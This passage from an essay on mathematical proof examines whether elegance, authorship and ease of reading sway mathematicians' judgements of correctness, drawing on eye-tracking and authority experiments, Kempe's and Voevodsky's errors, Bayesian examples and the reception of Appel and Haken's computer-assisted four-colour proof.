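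ab ≤ ∫₀ᵃ φ(x) dx + ∫₀ᵇ ψ(y) dy

The simplest case is φ(x) = x, which gives ab ≤ a²/2 + b²/2. With a = 3 and b = 1, the inequality becomes 3 ≤ 5.

A graph of the curve y = φ(x) shows why the inequality holds. The first integral is the area under the curve from 0 to a, and the second is the area between the curve and the vertical axis, up to height b. Together these regions always cover the rectangle with sides a and b, and usually extend beyond it.

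In the first experiment, 56 mathematicians in the United States and 58 British undergraduates saw two pictures of these regions, and some also saw a paragraph describing the pictures. They then chose one of five statements about how well the evidence supported the claim, from "definitely true" to no useful information. Among the mathematicians, 19 of the 28 who saw the paragraph chose "definitely true" (68 per cent), compared with nine of the 28 who saw only the pictures (32 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference is wide, from about 11 to 60 percentage points. Among the students, 13 of the 34 who saw the paragraph chose "definitely true" (38 per cent), compared with two of the 24 who saw only the pictures (8 per cent).

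The paragraph might simply have helped people see which parts of the pictures mattered. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 24 mathematicians and 39 students, in which participants who didn't get the paragraph saw a picture with arrows pointing to the important regions. Those who read the paragraph still found the evidence more convincing.

Inglis and Mejía-Ramos think that mathematicians worry less about relying on a picture when words accompany it, even if the words only restate what the picture shows. They say the paragraph gave no deductive support to the claim, but this is debatable, because the paragraph explained why one curve represents both functions, used "therefore" to connect each integral with an area, and compared the combined area with the rectangle. A mathematician could reasonably regard this explanation as the missing part of an informal proof. If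 she did, she had a mathematical reason to be more convinced, and the experiment doesn't show that presentation alone changed her mind.

We also can't conclude much about elegance from this result, because some people would find the picture more elegant without the paragraph, which made the argument longer and more like a conventional proof. Perhaps mathematicians are more comfortable accepting arguments in a familiar form, whether or not they find them beautiful.

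### The same proof from a colleague and a student

Knowing who wrote a proof can also change how much detail a reader expects from it. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, interviewed nine mathematicians at one American university about three short proofs. One shows that there are 100 consecutive whole numbers with no prime among them. If 101! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 101, then 101! + 2 is divisible by 2, 101! + 3 by 3, and so on up to 101! + 101.

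The researchers left small steps out of each proof. They first told the mathematicians that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture, and asked whether the proofs were correct and suitable for teaching. The mathematicians generally approved. Later the researchers presented the same proofs as students' work, asked again whether they were correct, and asked for a mark out of ten for each. This time the mathematicians were more critical of the gaps.

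One mathematician said she read the colleague's version assuming it would be "correct and good". If she had noticed a mistake, she would have wondered whether a student had copied the lecture wrongly. Another thought a gap in a textbook proof could be useful because it makes students think. A third would have accepted the shorter proof about consecutive numbers from a student on an advanced course, but would have found it less convincing from a beginner.

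These answers may have had little to do with whether the mathematicians thought the reasoning was valid. A reader can assume that an expert who leaves out an easy step knows how to fill it in, but a teacher has to check whether a student does. Davies and colleagues also showed everyone the colleague's versions first, so the mathematicians might have been stricter later because they were reading the proofs again or because they now had to give marks.

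One mathematician said she might take about 10 per cent off a student's proof that was correct and well presented but not as elegant or streamlined as it could be, to show the student that there was room for improvement. Here, elegance affected the mark but not her judgement that the proof was correct.

### How mathematicians read when checking a proof

Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they decided, with no time limit, whether six short arguments were valid.

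| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Three arguments with clear mistakes | 0, 0 and 0 | 9, 11 and 8 |
| Awkwardly written proof about multiples of 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Very short proof of the same theorem | 5 | 4 |
| The integral of 1/x | 6 | 11 |

The flawed proof about primes described above was one of the arguments with clear mistakes. All 12 mathematicians rejected it, although it is neatly written and only one of its nine lines is false. So tidy writing doesn't stop mathematicians from catching an obvious error in a short proof when they are asked to check it. The undergraduates accepted the three flawed arguments about half the time.

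The two proofs about multiples of 3 are more interesting for the question of style. Both were meant to show that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. The author of the longer one supposes that n is not a multiple of 3 and considers numbers of the form 3k + 1 and 3k + 2. Their squares are

(3k + 1)² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1

(3k + 2)² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1

Neither is divisible by 3, which proves the theorem. But the author never properly explains how k is related to n, and introduces the second case with "Now we will do the other possibility". Five of the 12 mathematicians called this proof invalid. One of them complained that it had most of the ingredients, but in the wrong order and without enough explanation.

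Clumsy writing may have led the five mathematicians to reject a sound argument, but Inglis and Alcock treat the proof's validity as debatable, and some of the five may have thought the missing explanations were real gaps. The researchers did not test a tidy version, so we can't tell how many of the five would have accepted one.

In the shorter proof, the author writes n² = 3x as nn = 3x and immediately concludes that 3 divides n. The conclusion follows because 3 is prime, but the author doesn't give that reason. The same reasoning would fail for 4, which divides 2 × 2 but not 2. Seven of the 12 mathematicians rejected this proof despite its brevity.

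The eye movements help explain why the mathematicians did better than the students. The mathematicians spent 45 per cent of their reading time on formulas, compared with 55 per cent for the students. They also moved between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra moves were between neighbouring lines. In the flawed proof about primes, the mathematicians' tendency to go back a line when a step needed a reason was about three times as strong as the students'. The mathematicians seem to have worked harder to find out why each line followed, although eye movements can't show what a reader is thinking.

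Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, recorded people's eye movements when they were told to check a proof and when they were told to understand it, and found negligible differences. A mathematician who reads a proof to understand it may look for the reasons behind its steps much as a referee would. This is a reason to be careful in applying the research on repeated trivia, where judging a statement's truth at first sight almost removes the effect of repetition.

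A study of longer texts suggests that mathematicians don't always know how they read. In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) asked ten mathematicians each to read a research paper of their choice as if reviewing it for a database. The papers were between four and 53 pages long, and reading them took between 17 and 65 minutes. None of the ten skimmed the paper first, by the researchers' definition, yet 92 per cent of the mathematicians in Mejia-Ramos and Weber's survey said it was not uncommon for them to skim a published proof before reading it line by line. "Skimming" may have meant different things in the two studies. Many of the mathematicians who asked about the results of the authority experiments were also surprised by them. So if a mathematician says that elegance never affects her judgement of whether a proof is correct, that isn't strong evidence.

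### Kempe's four-colour proof

Most of the arguments in these experiments were short enough to check in one sitting. Mathematicians have accepted some longer proofs for years despite serious errors. Greiffenhagen mentions Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours.

Kempe knew that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He imagined removing this country, colouring the rest of the map with four colours and putting the country back. This is difficult only if its neighbours already use all four colours.

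Suppose the missing country has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it. Kempe looked at the countries that can be reached from the red neighbour by passing only through red and blue countries. If they don't include the blue neighbour, we can swap red and blue throughout this group, which makes red available for the missing country. If they do include it, a chain of red and blue countries separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. We can then swap green and yellow on the green neighbour's side of the chain, which makes green available.

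This part of the proof is correct. With five neighbours, though, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. Each is safe by itself, but making both can leave two neighbouring countries with the same colour. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890, 11 years after Kempe published. Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough, but could not repair the proof for four.

Elegance could explain the long delay, since swapping colours along a chain is a simple and ingenious idea. Familiarity could also explain it, since a reader who has just followed a correct argument for four neighbours may expect the same method to work for five and read that case less carefully. Kempe's reputation may have contributed too, as he was already known for his work on mechanical linkages and became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 1881.

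But the error may simply have been hard to find. William Story, an editor at the journal that published the proof, added a note covering some special cases Kempe had overlooked. He must have read the paper with some care, yet he missed the fatal mistake. Most mathematicians didn't need the theorem for their own work, so they had little reason to look as closely as he did. Our main evidence that people accepted the proof is that they repeated the result and raised no public objection for 11 years. We can't tell from this why they were convinced or how many of them had checked the proof.

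### Voevodsky's mistaken lemma

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, explained a long-lived error in his own work in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). In the early 1990s he wrote a paper that became part of the foundations of motivic cohomology, a theory that connects algebra and geometry. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research. Voevodsky discovered the error only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material at the Institute for Advanced Study while a colleague, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. The proof of an important lemma was wrong, and the lemma could not be saved as stated. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for all the applications, and he published a corrected version in 2006.

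Voevodsky's explanation was that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it is hard to check, comes from an author they trust and looks like arguments they know to be correct. This explanation involves reputation and familiarity but not elegance. It also suggests that an argument can go unchecked because it is difficult, which is the opposite of what we would expect if errors survived mainly in proofs that are easy to read.

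This agrees with the model proposed by Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in which reputation matters most when readers are left in doubt. But Voevodsky could only infer why other people missed his mistake. He also had a strong personal interest in the subject, because the experience helped persuade him that mathematicians should use computers to check their proofs. People may also have missed the mistake because the weaker lemma was enough for every application, so there were no false results that might have alerted them to it.

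In the same essay, Voevodsky described an error in a paper he had written with Mikhail Kapranov. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to their main result, but did not identify the mistake in their proof. Voevodsky remained sure that the paper was correct until 2013. Other mathematicians stopped using the result, apparently because they doubted it, but none of them publicly challenged its authors. Voevodsky thought they kept quiet partly because he and Kapranov had strong reputations.

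Individual cases like these can't separate the effects of elegance, reputation and familiarity, because each proof had only one author and one style. A larger collection might help, such as Lecat's 1935 list of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, which Greiffenhagen mentions. Historians could mix flawed proofs from such a list with sound proofs from the same period, and ask mathematicians who don't know which are flawed to rate their elegance. They could then check whether errors in the more elegant proofs took longer to find, after allowing for how difficult the proofs were and how many people used them. The list would still leave out errors that nobody had found.

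## When is elegance good evidence that a proof is correct?

If mathematicians do accept elegant proofs more readily than clumsy ones, they may have good reason. Elegant proofs might be correct more often, and a sensible reader would then trust them a little more. A reader is biased only if she gives elegance more weight than it deserves as evidence.

An invented example shows how much weight that might be. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 proofs, of which 700 are correct. Of the correct proofs, 60 per cent look elegant, which makes 420. Of the 300 flawed ones, 30 per cent look elegant, which makes 90. So 420 of the 510 elegant proofs are correct, or about 82 per cent, compared with 280 of the other 490, or 57 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

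P(correct | elegant) = (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82

If flawed proofs look elegant as often as correct ones, 180 flawed proofs look elegant, and 420 of the 600 elegant proofs are correct. That is 70 per cent, the same estimate the reader would have made without considering the style.

In the first case, elegance is twice as common in correct proofs as in flawed ones, so it doubles the odds that a proof is correct, from 7:3 to 14:3. This raises the probability from 70 per cent to about 82 per cent. A reader who stays at 70 per cent is ignoring useful evidence, while one who jumps to 95 per cent is giving it too much weight, since that would require elegance to be about eight times as common in correct proofs as in flawed ones.

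We have little beyond anecdotes about how often published proofs are wrong, as the essayist Gwern notes in *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks*. The initial chance that a proof is correct matters a good deal. If only one in 100 claimed solutions to a famous problem is right, then even if elegance doubled the odds, the chance would rise to only about 2 per cent.

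Elegance might be better evidence that a proof is correct when it comes from the argument itself than when it comes from the typesetting. Schwarz (2023) points out that something can seem both beautiful and true even when it is easy to process for an incidental reason. If typesetting is what makes proofs seem elegant, we should expect flawed proofs to seem elegant about as often as correct ones.

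### Do shorter proofs contain fewer mistakes?

A short proof has fewer places to go wrong. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that every step is sound is

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95 for 50 steps

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 for 1,000 steps

*Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020) points out that, at this error rate, a proof with more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. Checking probably widens the gap in reliability between short and long proofs, because a referee with ten hours can spend 12 minutes on each of 50 steps but only 36 seconds on each of 1,000.

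This argument supports short proofs, though, and mathematicians' use of "beautiful" was almost uncorrelated with their use of "simple". It also assumes that we can count the steps. Mathematicians decide how much to leave out of an informal proof, so a proof can be short because it needs few steps or because the writer left steps out.

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, gives a proof of a few lines that leaves one step unjustified. A vector space is a collection of objects, such as arrows, that we can add together and scale. A linear functional is a rule that assigns a number to every vector and preserves addition and scaling. Each vector v also assigns a number to every functional, which is the functional's value at v. The proof requires showing that different vectors assign different numbers to at least one functional, or equivalently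 that if every functional is zero at v, then v is zero. Gowers states this step without giving a reason, and the printed version concludes that the functional is zero instead of the vector, a slip that many readers would correct without noticing. The usual way to fill the gap is to choose a basis, which is a system of coordinates for the space. Yet Gowers presents the proof as natural because its main construction doesn't involve choosing a basis.

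We could try counting the steps of the corresponding formal proof instead. Gowers compares published proofs to blueprints, detailed enough to convince experts that a formal proof exists. But Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, argues that formal derivations are so long that, given what we know now, no link between them and ordinary proofs can add to our confidence in a theorem. His argument is weaker for the growing number of theorems that people have formalised.

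The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. An author who misunderstands a definition may get a whole section wrong. Suppose the 1,000 steps fall into 20 sections of 50, and the steps in each section are either all right or all wrong. If each step still has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole proof is sound is 0.999²⁰, or about 98 per cent. Real errors are surely less closely linked than this, but any such clustering makes a long proof more likely to be correct than it would be if errors were independent.

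A theorem can still be true when a step in its proof is wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, describes four substantive errors in his publications, none of which affected the main message of the paper. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, argue that people are more likely to be able to repair local errors if the proof has a clear strategy for dealing with its main difficulties, especially one that resembles strategies that have worked before. If people can repair nine errors in ten, the chance of an error they can't repair falls to 0.01 per cent per step, and a proof of 1,000 steps has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. The proof as written may still be invalid, but it will usually be safe to rely on the theorem. A clear strategy is arguably a kind of elegance, and a very long proof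 can have one.

*Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* offers another reason for confidence in long proofs, based on networks of claims taken from machine-aided proofs. A path of argument through such a network gets weaker as it gets longer, but the number of paths increases. If three independent paths each had a 50 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 87.5 per cent. Paths through a real proof share many steps, so the gain would be smaller. In the paper's model, people also reason backwards, from what a claim would explain to the claim itself, and their confidence can jump from uncertainty to near certainty. But the model describes how people come to believe a proof, and they could be nearly certain and wrong.

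### When does ease of processing track truth?

In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) defend people who rely on processing fluency to judge what is true, although researchers have often treated its effect on belief as an error. They follow the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who thinks a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is reliable enough. Reber and Unkelbach count a process as reliable enough if it does better than chance, which for a choice between "true" and "false" means being right more than half the time.

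They consider only statements that a person has met before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally easy to process. Bayes' rule then reduces to

P(true | easy) = P(true)

A person who believes statements that are easy to process will do better than chance as long as most of the statements she has met before are true. Reber and Unkelbach think they usually are. Only one figure for the height of the Great Pyramid is true and countless others are false, so people should come across the true figure most often unless a particular falsehood catches on. Speakers also generally say what they believe.

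This defence doesn't help someone checking a proof. If true and false statements are equally easy to read, she can't use ease to tell which are true, just as the journal couldn't use elegance to tell correct proofs from flawed ones when it was equally common in both. Her confidence in a statement then comes entirely from the share of statements that are true.

Reber and Unkelbach's standard can also be too strict, as a reviewer's example in one of their footnotes shows. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of all possible statements is true, including statements the person has never come across. If a third of the true statements are easy to process, compared with one in 1,000 of the false ones, an easy statement has about a 25 per cent chance of being true. Someone who believed it would probably be wrong, although ease would have raised the chance of truth 250-fold. Reber and Unkelbach reply that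 they are interested only in statements the person has come across, but the example still shows that a cue can be strong evidence without being enough to justify belief.

Ease might still be evidence that a proof is correct, for a different reason. Reber and Unkelbach describe experiments in which people processed three words more easily when the words were related in meaning, even if they hadn't noticed the relation. A proof might likewise feel easier to an expert because its steps fit together and agree with what she knows, and a flawed proof might feel wrong before she can say why.

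A proof may seem easy to read because the reader already believes the theorem. In five experiments with a total of 712 participants, *Truth feels easy* found that people judged statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false. When people didn't know which statements were true, they didn't judge the true ones easier to read. If the same holds for proofs, a referee who already believes a theorem may find its proof easier to read and take that ease as further evidence for the theorem, and so count the same evidence twice.

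Ease can also indicate different things in different contexts. Reber and Unkelbach give the example of an experienced reader of murder mysteries, who knows that the obvious suspect is never guilty. Similarly, a proof that is easy to follow is reassuring in a textbook, but less so when it is meant to settle a question that specialists have failed to answer for a century.

### Taste as a record of past success

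Experience might teach mathematicians which features of a proof tend to go with correctness. In *Mathematical Beauty and the Evolution of the Standards of Mathematical Proof*, McAllister describes a process of this kind in science, the "aesthetic induction", in which scientists value a property such as symmetry roughly in proportion to how successful past theories with that property have been. He conjectures that mathematicians' taste in proofs develops in the same way. If so, a mathematician's sense of beauty reflects what has worked before, so it deserves some weight as evidence.

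If mathematicians' taste is shaped by past successes, it would change more slowly than the theories it is used to judge. McAllister's main example is quantum theory. Successful theories in classical physics had let people picture what was happening, for instance by imagining atoms as tiny billiard balls, and physicists came to value this. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg produced a theory of subatomic particles that offered no such picture. Many physicists found it repulsive, partly because they were unfamiliar with its mathematics. Erwin Schrödinger soon offered an alternative that seemed easier to picture, and physicists quickly judged it more attractive. The two theories turned out to make the same predictions, so physicists had preferred one of two equally successful theories as a matter of taste. They gradually dropped the demand for pictures over several decades.

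McAllister finds a similar pattern in mathematics. He says mathematicians were at first revolted by negative and imaginary numbers, and came to like them as they proved useful. If this is how taste works, it will be least reliable when someone introduces a new kind of argument, which is also when mathematicians have the least experience to guide them.

The theory faces a further difficulty with proofs. Experiments can show that an attractive physical theory has failed, but a proof usually counts as a success once mathematicians have accepted it. If they accept some flawed proofs because they find them attractive, those proofs will count as successes and strengthen the taste that led to their acceptance. Mathematicians do find errors when they use a result, which limits this feedback, but many published results get little use.

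The connection may seem even stronger in hindsight. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 proofs are correct, and that 60 per cent of both the correct and the flawed ones look elegant at first, so that elegance is no evidence of correctness. If mathematicians eventually find all the errors and stop calling the flawed proofs elegant, they will remember 420 elegant proofs, all of them correct, and 580 others, of which only 280 (48 per cent) were correct. Elegance will seem to guarantee correctness, although it was no help to anyone who read the proofs before the errors were found. Anthologies of beautiful proofs have the same problem, since their editors leave out the flawed ones. To avoid it, readers would have to record how elegant a proof seems before anyone knows whether it is correct.

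### Why do mathematicians trust natural statements?

Theorems can be elegant, as well as proofs, and mathematicians often believe a statement long before anyone proves it. Gowers explains this with what he calls the no-coincidence principle, that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians are confident that every string of digits occurs in π as often as it would in a random sequence. If the digit 7 stopped appearing at some point, there would have to be an explanation, and nobody can imagine one. Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits without any sign of a pattern.

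Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes, has even stronger support. If we treat the primes as random, subject to a few obvious constraints, we can predict roughly how many ways there are to write a large even number as such a sum, and the predictions are remarkably accurate. For the conjecture to be false, they would have to hold for every number anyone has tested and then fail completely for some much larger one.

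The evidence is just as consistent with a rival conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes except for powers of 2^1,000,000,000. Nobody believes this, because it would take no coincidence for it to be false. It is also unnatural, by which Gowers means that it depends on an arbitrary constant. He contrasts two statements about groups, which are collections of operations, such as rotations, that we can combine and undo. One says that if doing any operation twice gets you back to where you started, the order in which you combine operations never matters. The other says the same with "five times" in place of "twice". The first is more natural, because the number 2 isn't really arbitrary here. It means that every operation undoes itself, and this leads directly to a proof:

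ab = (ab)⁻¹ = b⁻¹a⁻¹ = ba

The second statement is false. Gowers says that if it had been true, he would have expected it to be part of a general fact about all primes.

Simple patterns can mislead, however. The number e^(π√163) agrees with a whole number to 12 decimal places but isn't one. Similarly, joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but six points give at most 31 regions, not the 32 that the pattern suggests.

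A mathematician who thinks about the circle can see that doubling won't continue. The number of regions is never more than n⁴ for n points, and doubling eventually outgrows this. The simplest remaining formula is a polynomial of degree four, which predicts 31. Gowers supposes that she starts out 75 per cent confident that there is a neat exact formula, and that without one the chance of getting 31 would be about one in six. When she counts 31 regions, her confidence should rise to

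(3/4) / (3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4) = 18/19 ≈ 95 per cent

So simplicity can be good evidence, but what counts as the simplest answer depends on how much the mathematician knows.

Gowers writes about whether statements are true, but a true theorem can have an invalid proof, such as Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. Klowden and Tao say that mathematicians often accept plausible arguments with little checking and treat surprising ones very sceptically. This makes sense for someone who only wants to use the theorem, but a referee needs to be more careful, because she can't tell from the theorem's plausibility whether a particular step follows. Gowers also admits that he can't justify the no-coincidence principle. Mathematicians rely on it because it has worked, and he finds its success mysterious.

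### Judging a proof by its smell

Experienced mathematicians often form an opinion of a proof before checking any of it. Klowden and Tao compare this to noticing a smell. A proof smells good if it explains why the theorem holds and makes clear which parts are difficult, which are new and which are routine. They think this test has worked reasonably well until now, because people with good intuition tend to write proofs that are largely correct, while people without it tend to make superficial mistakes that make readers wary.

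Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008) includes three signs that concern presentation. The authors may not use TeX, the standard typesetting program for mathematics, may spend pages on standard material, or may dwell on the practical or philosophical importance of their result. Most of the other signs concern the argument. The authors may misunderstand the question, ignore earlier work, overlook a known result that rules out their approach, or go straight into technicalities without a new idea. They may promise a proof and end with phrases such as "seems to work". Their method may also appear to prove something much stronger, and perhaps false. The last sign is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. Aaronson considers this sign the hardest to apply but often the decisive one.

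Some of these signs have little to do with taste. For example, computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every case of a puzzle called 3SAT, but they have a fast method for a simpler version, 2SAT. If a proof that 3SAT is hard would also work for 2SAT, it must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found the faulty line.

A paper's presentation is evidence of whether it is correct only because of who tends to write that way. Aaronson guesses that at least 60 per cent of wrong breakthroughs fail the TeX test, and names only two researchers with real breakthroughs who don't use TeX. Suppose that 2 per cent of correct papers fail it. Failing then divides the odds that a paper is right by 30, while passing multiplies them by only about 2.5. So a bad sign can be much stronger evidence than a good one. Authors can also learn to avoid the bad signs without improving their mathematics,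 and AI systems may make polished writing even less informative.

Experts don't always agree on whether a proof looks correct. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast method for testing whether a number is prime, and their proof was correct. A reader of Aaronson's list commented that their paper showed three of the warning signs, including weak techniques and the lack of a new idea. Aaronson disagreed, saying he had seen a big new idea in it when he first read it.

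### Choosing what to read and deciding what to accept

Aaronson designed his list to help him decide in ten minutes whether a paper was worth reading. He warns that a paper can show some of the signs and be right, or show none and be wrong. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) also presents his list as an initial screen. It mentions Gerhard Opfer's proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Opfer had just announced the proof, and it already appeared unsound.

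A test can be excellent for choosing which proofs to read and still be a poor basis for accepting them. Suppose that ten of 1,000 claimed solutions to famous problems are right, and that an expert, going by instinct, selects nine of those ten and only 5 per cent of the rest. She then has about 59 papers to read instead of 1,000, and has missed only one correct solution. But only nine of the 59, or about 15 per cent, are right.

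A mathematician who reads a bad paper loses some time, but if she accepts a false theorem, other people may build on it. When the logician Edward Nelson claimed in 2011 that the Peano axioms, the standard rules for whole-number arithmetic, contradict each other, mathematicians had good reason to doubt him. Someone settled the matter by pointing out a specific flaw in his argument, which Nelson readily acknowledged.

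Klowden and Tao worry that mathematicians are starting to use smell for both purposes. In some fields, leading papers are routinely more than 100 pages long, and referees don't always check them line by line unless the result is especially important. Referees therefore rely more on their overall impression, even though a long paper has more places where a mistake could go unnoticed.

When a referee checks a proof carefully, its elegance should do little to change the chance that it is correct. Suppose she accepts 95 per cent of correct proofs and 10 per cent of flawed ones. Her acceptance raises the chance that a proof is correct from 70 to about 96 per cent. If the proof is also elegant, and elegance is twice as common in correct proofs, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. But this assumes that she is equally good at finding errors in elegant and inelegant proofs. If she accepts 20 per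 cent of flawed proofs that look elegant, perhaps because she reads smooth passages less closely, the chance falls back to about 96 per cent.

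## Were computer-assisted proofs distrusted because they were ugly or because people could not check them?

A referee who has checked a proof carefully has little need to use its elegance as evidence that it is correct, but some proofs are too long for anyone to check. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that relied on more than 1,000 hours of computer time. Many mathematicians disliked it and some doubted it. Since the proof was both ugly and impossible to check by hand, either feature could explain the doubts. Other people later confirmed the theorem in new ways, but nobody found a beautiful proof, which helps to separate the two explanations.

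### From infinitely many maps to a finite list

Appel and Haken followed the same plan as Kempe's failed proof of 1879. If some maps need five colours, one of them has the fewest countries. To show that no such map exists, they needed a list of configurations, which are small groups of neighbouring countries. The list has to be unavoidable, meaning that every map contains at least one configuration from the list. Each configuration also has to be reducible, meaning that we can extend any four-colouring of the rest of the map to the configuration, perhaps after swapping colours along chains as Kempe did. The smallest map that needs five colours would contain a configuration from the list. The rest of that map has fewer countries, so we can colour it with four colours and then extend the colouring to the whole map, which contradicts the assumption that the map needs five.

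Kempe's list consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five neighbours, and his argument failed for the country with five, the pentagon. According to Robin Wilson, a historian of the problem, later mathematicians replaced the pentagon with larger configurations. In 1904 Paul Wernicke proved that a map in which every country has at least five neighbours must contain two adjacent pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon.

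Heinrich Heesch later invented a method called discharging, which gives a short proof of Wernicke's result. Suppose a map contains neither pair. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each corner. Give each country with k sides a charge of 6 − k, so that a pentagon has 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. Euler's formula for maps implies that the charges add up to 12. Now move a fifth of a unit from each pentagon to each of its five neighbours, all of which have at least seven sides. The pentagons end up with zero. No two pentagons touch, so at most half the neighbours of any country are pentagons, and the final charge of a country with k sides is at most

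6 − k + k/10

This is negative whenever k is 7 or more. No country now has a positive charge, but the total is still 12, which is impossible.

In 1913 G. D. Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four pentagons, which has a ring of six countries around it, is reducible. Apart from renaming the colours, there are 31 ways to colour the ring. Sixteen extend directly to the diamond, and the other 15 do so after suitable swaps. A person can check 31 colourings, but the number roughly triples with each country added to the ring, and reaches 199,291 for a ring of 14, the largest that Appel and Haken needed.

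The computer mainly tested whether each configuration was reducible. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take someone about five years of 40-hour weeks. They announced a list of 1,936 configurations and cut it to 1,482 for publication by removing unnecessary ones. They worked out by hand the final argument that the list was unavoidable, using 487 discharging rules and examining about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries.

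### What mathematicians objected to

Haken presented the proof at a meeting in Toronto in the summer of 1976. Donald Albers, who reported on the event, had expected a great ovation but heard only polite applause. Many mathematicians told him they were uneasy about the computer's role, and some suggested, or perhaps hoped, that the printouts contained an error.

One objection was that the proof might be wrong, since programs have bugs and machines occasionally malfunction. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recalls the mathematician Oscar Lanford's rule that anyone who relies on a program must prove it correct, and must also understand how the computer rounds numbers and how its operating system works. But people also worried about the part done by hand. *Graph Coloring and Machine Proofs in Computer Science* reports that when Haken's son Armin lectured on the proof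 at Berkeley, listeners over 40 could not be convinced that a proof by computer was correct, while younger ones were more worried about the 700 pages of hand calculations.

Another objection was that nobody could survey the proof, meaning read it through and check it. The number theorist Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had raised this problem in 1970 about a computer calculation of his own. He thought that such a result could be verified only if someone else attacked the problem with a different program on a different machine, and that it was right to describe the work as one would describe an experiment. A proof that nobody can survey may still be reliable. Ted Swart, who was working on the four-colour problem himself, pointed out that people get tired and make slips, whereas computers do not tire.

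Mathematicians also complained that the proof didn't explain the theorem. The existence of an unavoidable set of reducible configurations seemed to Ian Stewart to be "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Someone can make this complaint and still be completely confident that the proof is valid. A proof can also be easy to survey and still explain little.

Appel agreed that mathematics should be clean and elegant and that his proof was not. In *Ugly Mathematics*, Montano Juarez compares proofs with narratives and argues that the ugliness of computer-assisted proofs has no essential connection with weaknesses in the evidence. An ugly proof may simply leave mathematicians uninspired. Some of the reactions in the 1970s and later support him. Erdős wrote in 1991 that he would be much happier with a proof that didn't use a computer but was "willing to accept" this one (*Coloring graphs using topology*,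 2014). The head of one mathematics department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He complained that they had settled the problem by "totally inappropriate means", so no first-rate mathematician would now bother to look for a decent proof. He didn't say that the proof was wrong, and his complaint assumed that people would accept it.

Other remarks are harder to classify. When an interviewer asked Rota in 1985 whether a computer proof had settled the four-colour conjecture, he answered "Not really". He added that a proof should be insightful as well as correct, and that he wanted a "rational proof" with new ideas in it. Mathematicians who said they did not accept the proof may sometimes have wanted a better one without doubting the theorem.

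### Did the proof change what counts as a proof?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that before computer-assisted proofs, mathematicians had been able to survey every proof they accepted. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who come to accept the results of a genius named Simon on his word. When a proof needs a step that nobody else can follow, they write "Simon says" in its place. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer is logically much the same, but that we have better reasons to trust computers.

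*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) sets out the main premise of his argument, that carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims. We can lay out the reasoning in steps:

1. The program reported that every configuration on the list is reducible.
2. Carefully written programs reliably output true claims.
3. So every configuration on the list is reducible.
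4. The list is unavoidable, as people showed by ordinary mathematics.
5. So four colours are enough for every map.

We know the second step from experience, just as we know from experience that a thermometer is reliable. Tymoczko concluded that we do know the four-colour theorem, but that part of our knowledge of it is empirical. People had thought that mathematical knowledge rested on reason alone.

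Paul Teller argued in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. He held that a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether anyone can survey it, so mathematicians had found a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that the proof of the four-color theorem rested partly on experience but denied that this was new, because someone doing a long calculation on paper also assumes that her memory and arithmetic are reliable.

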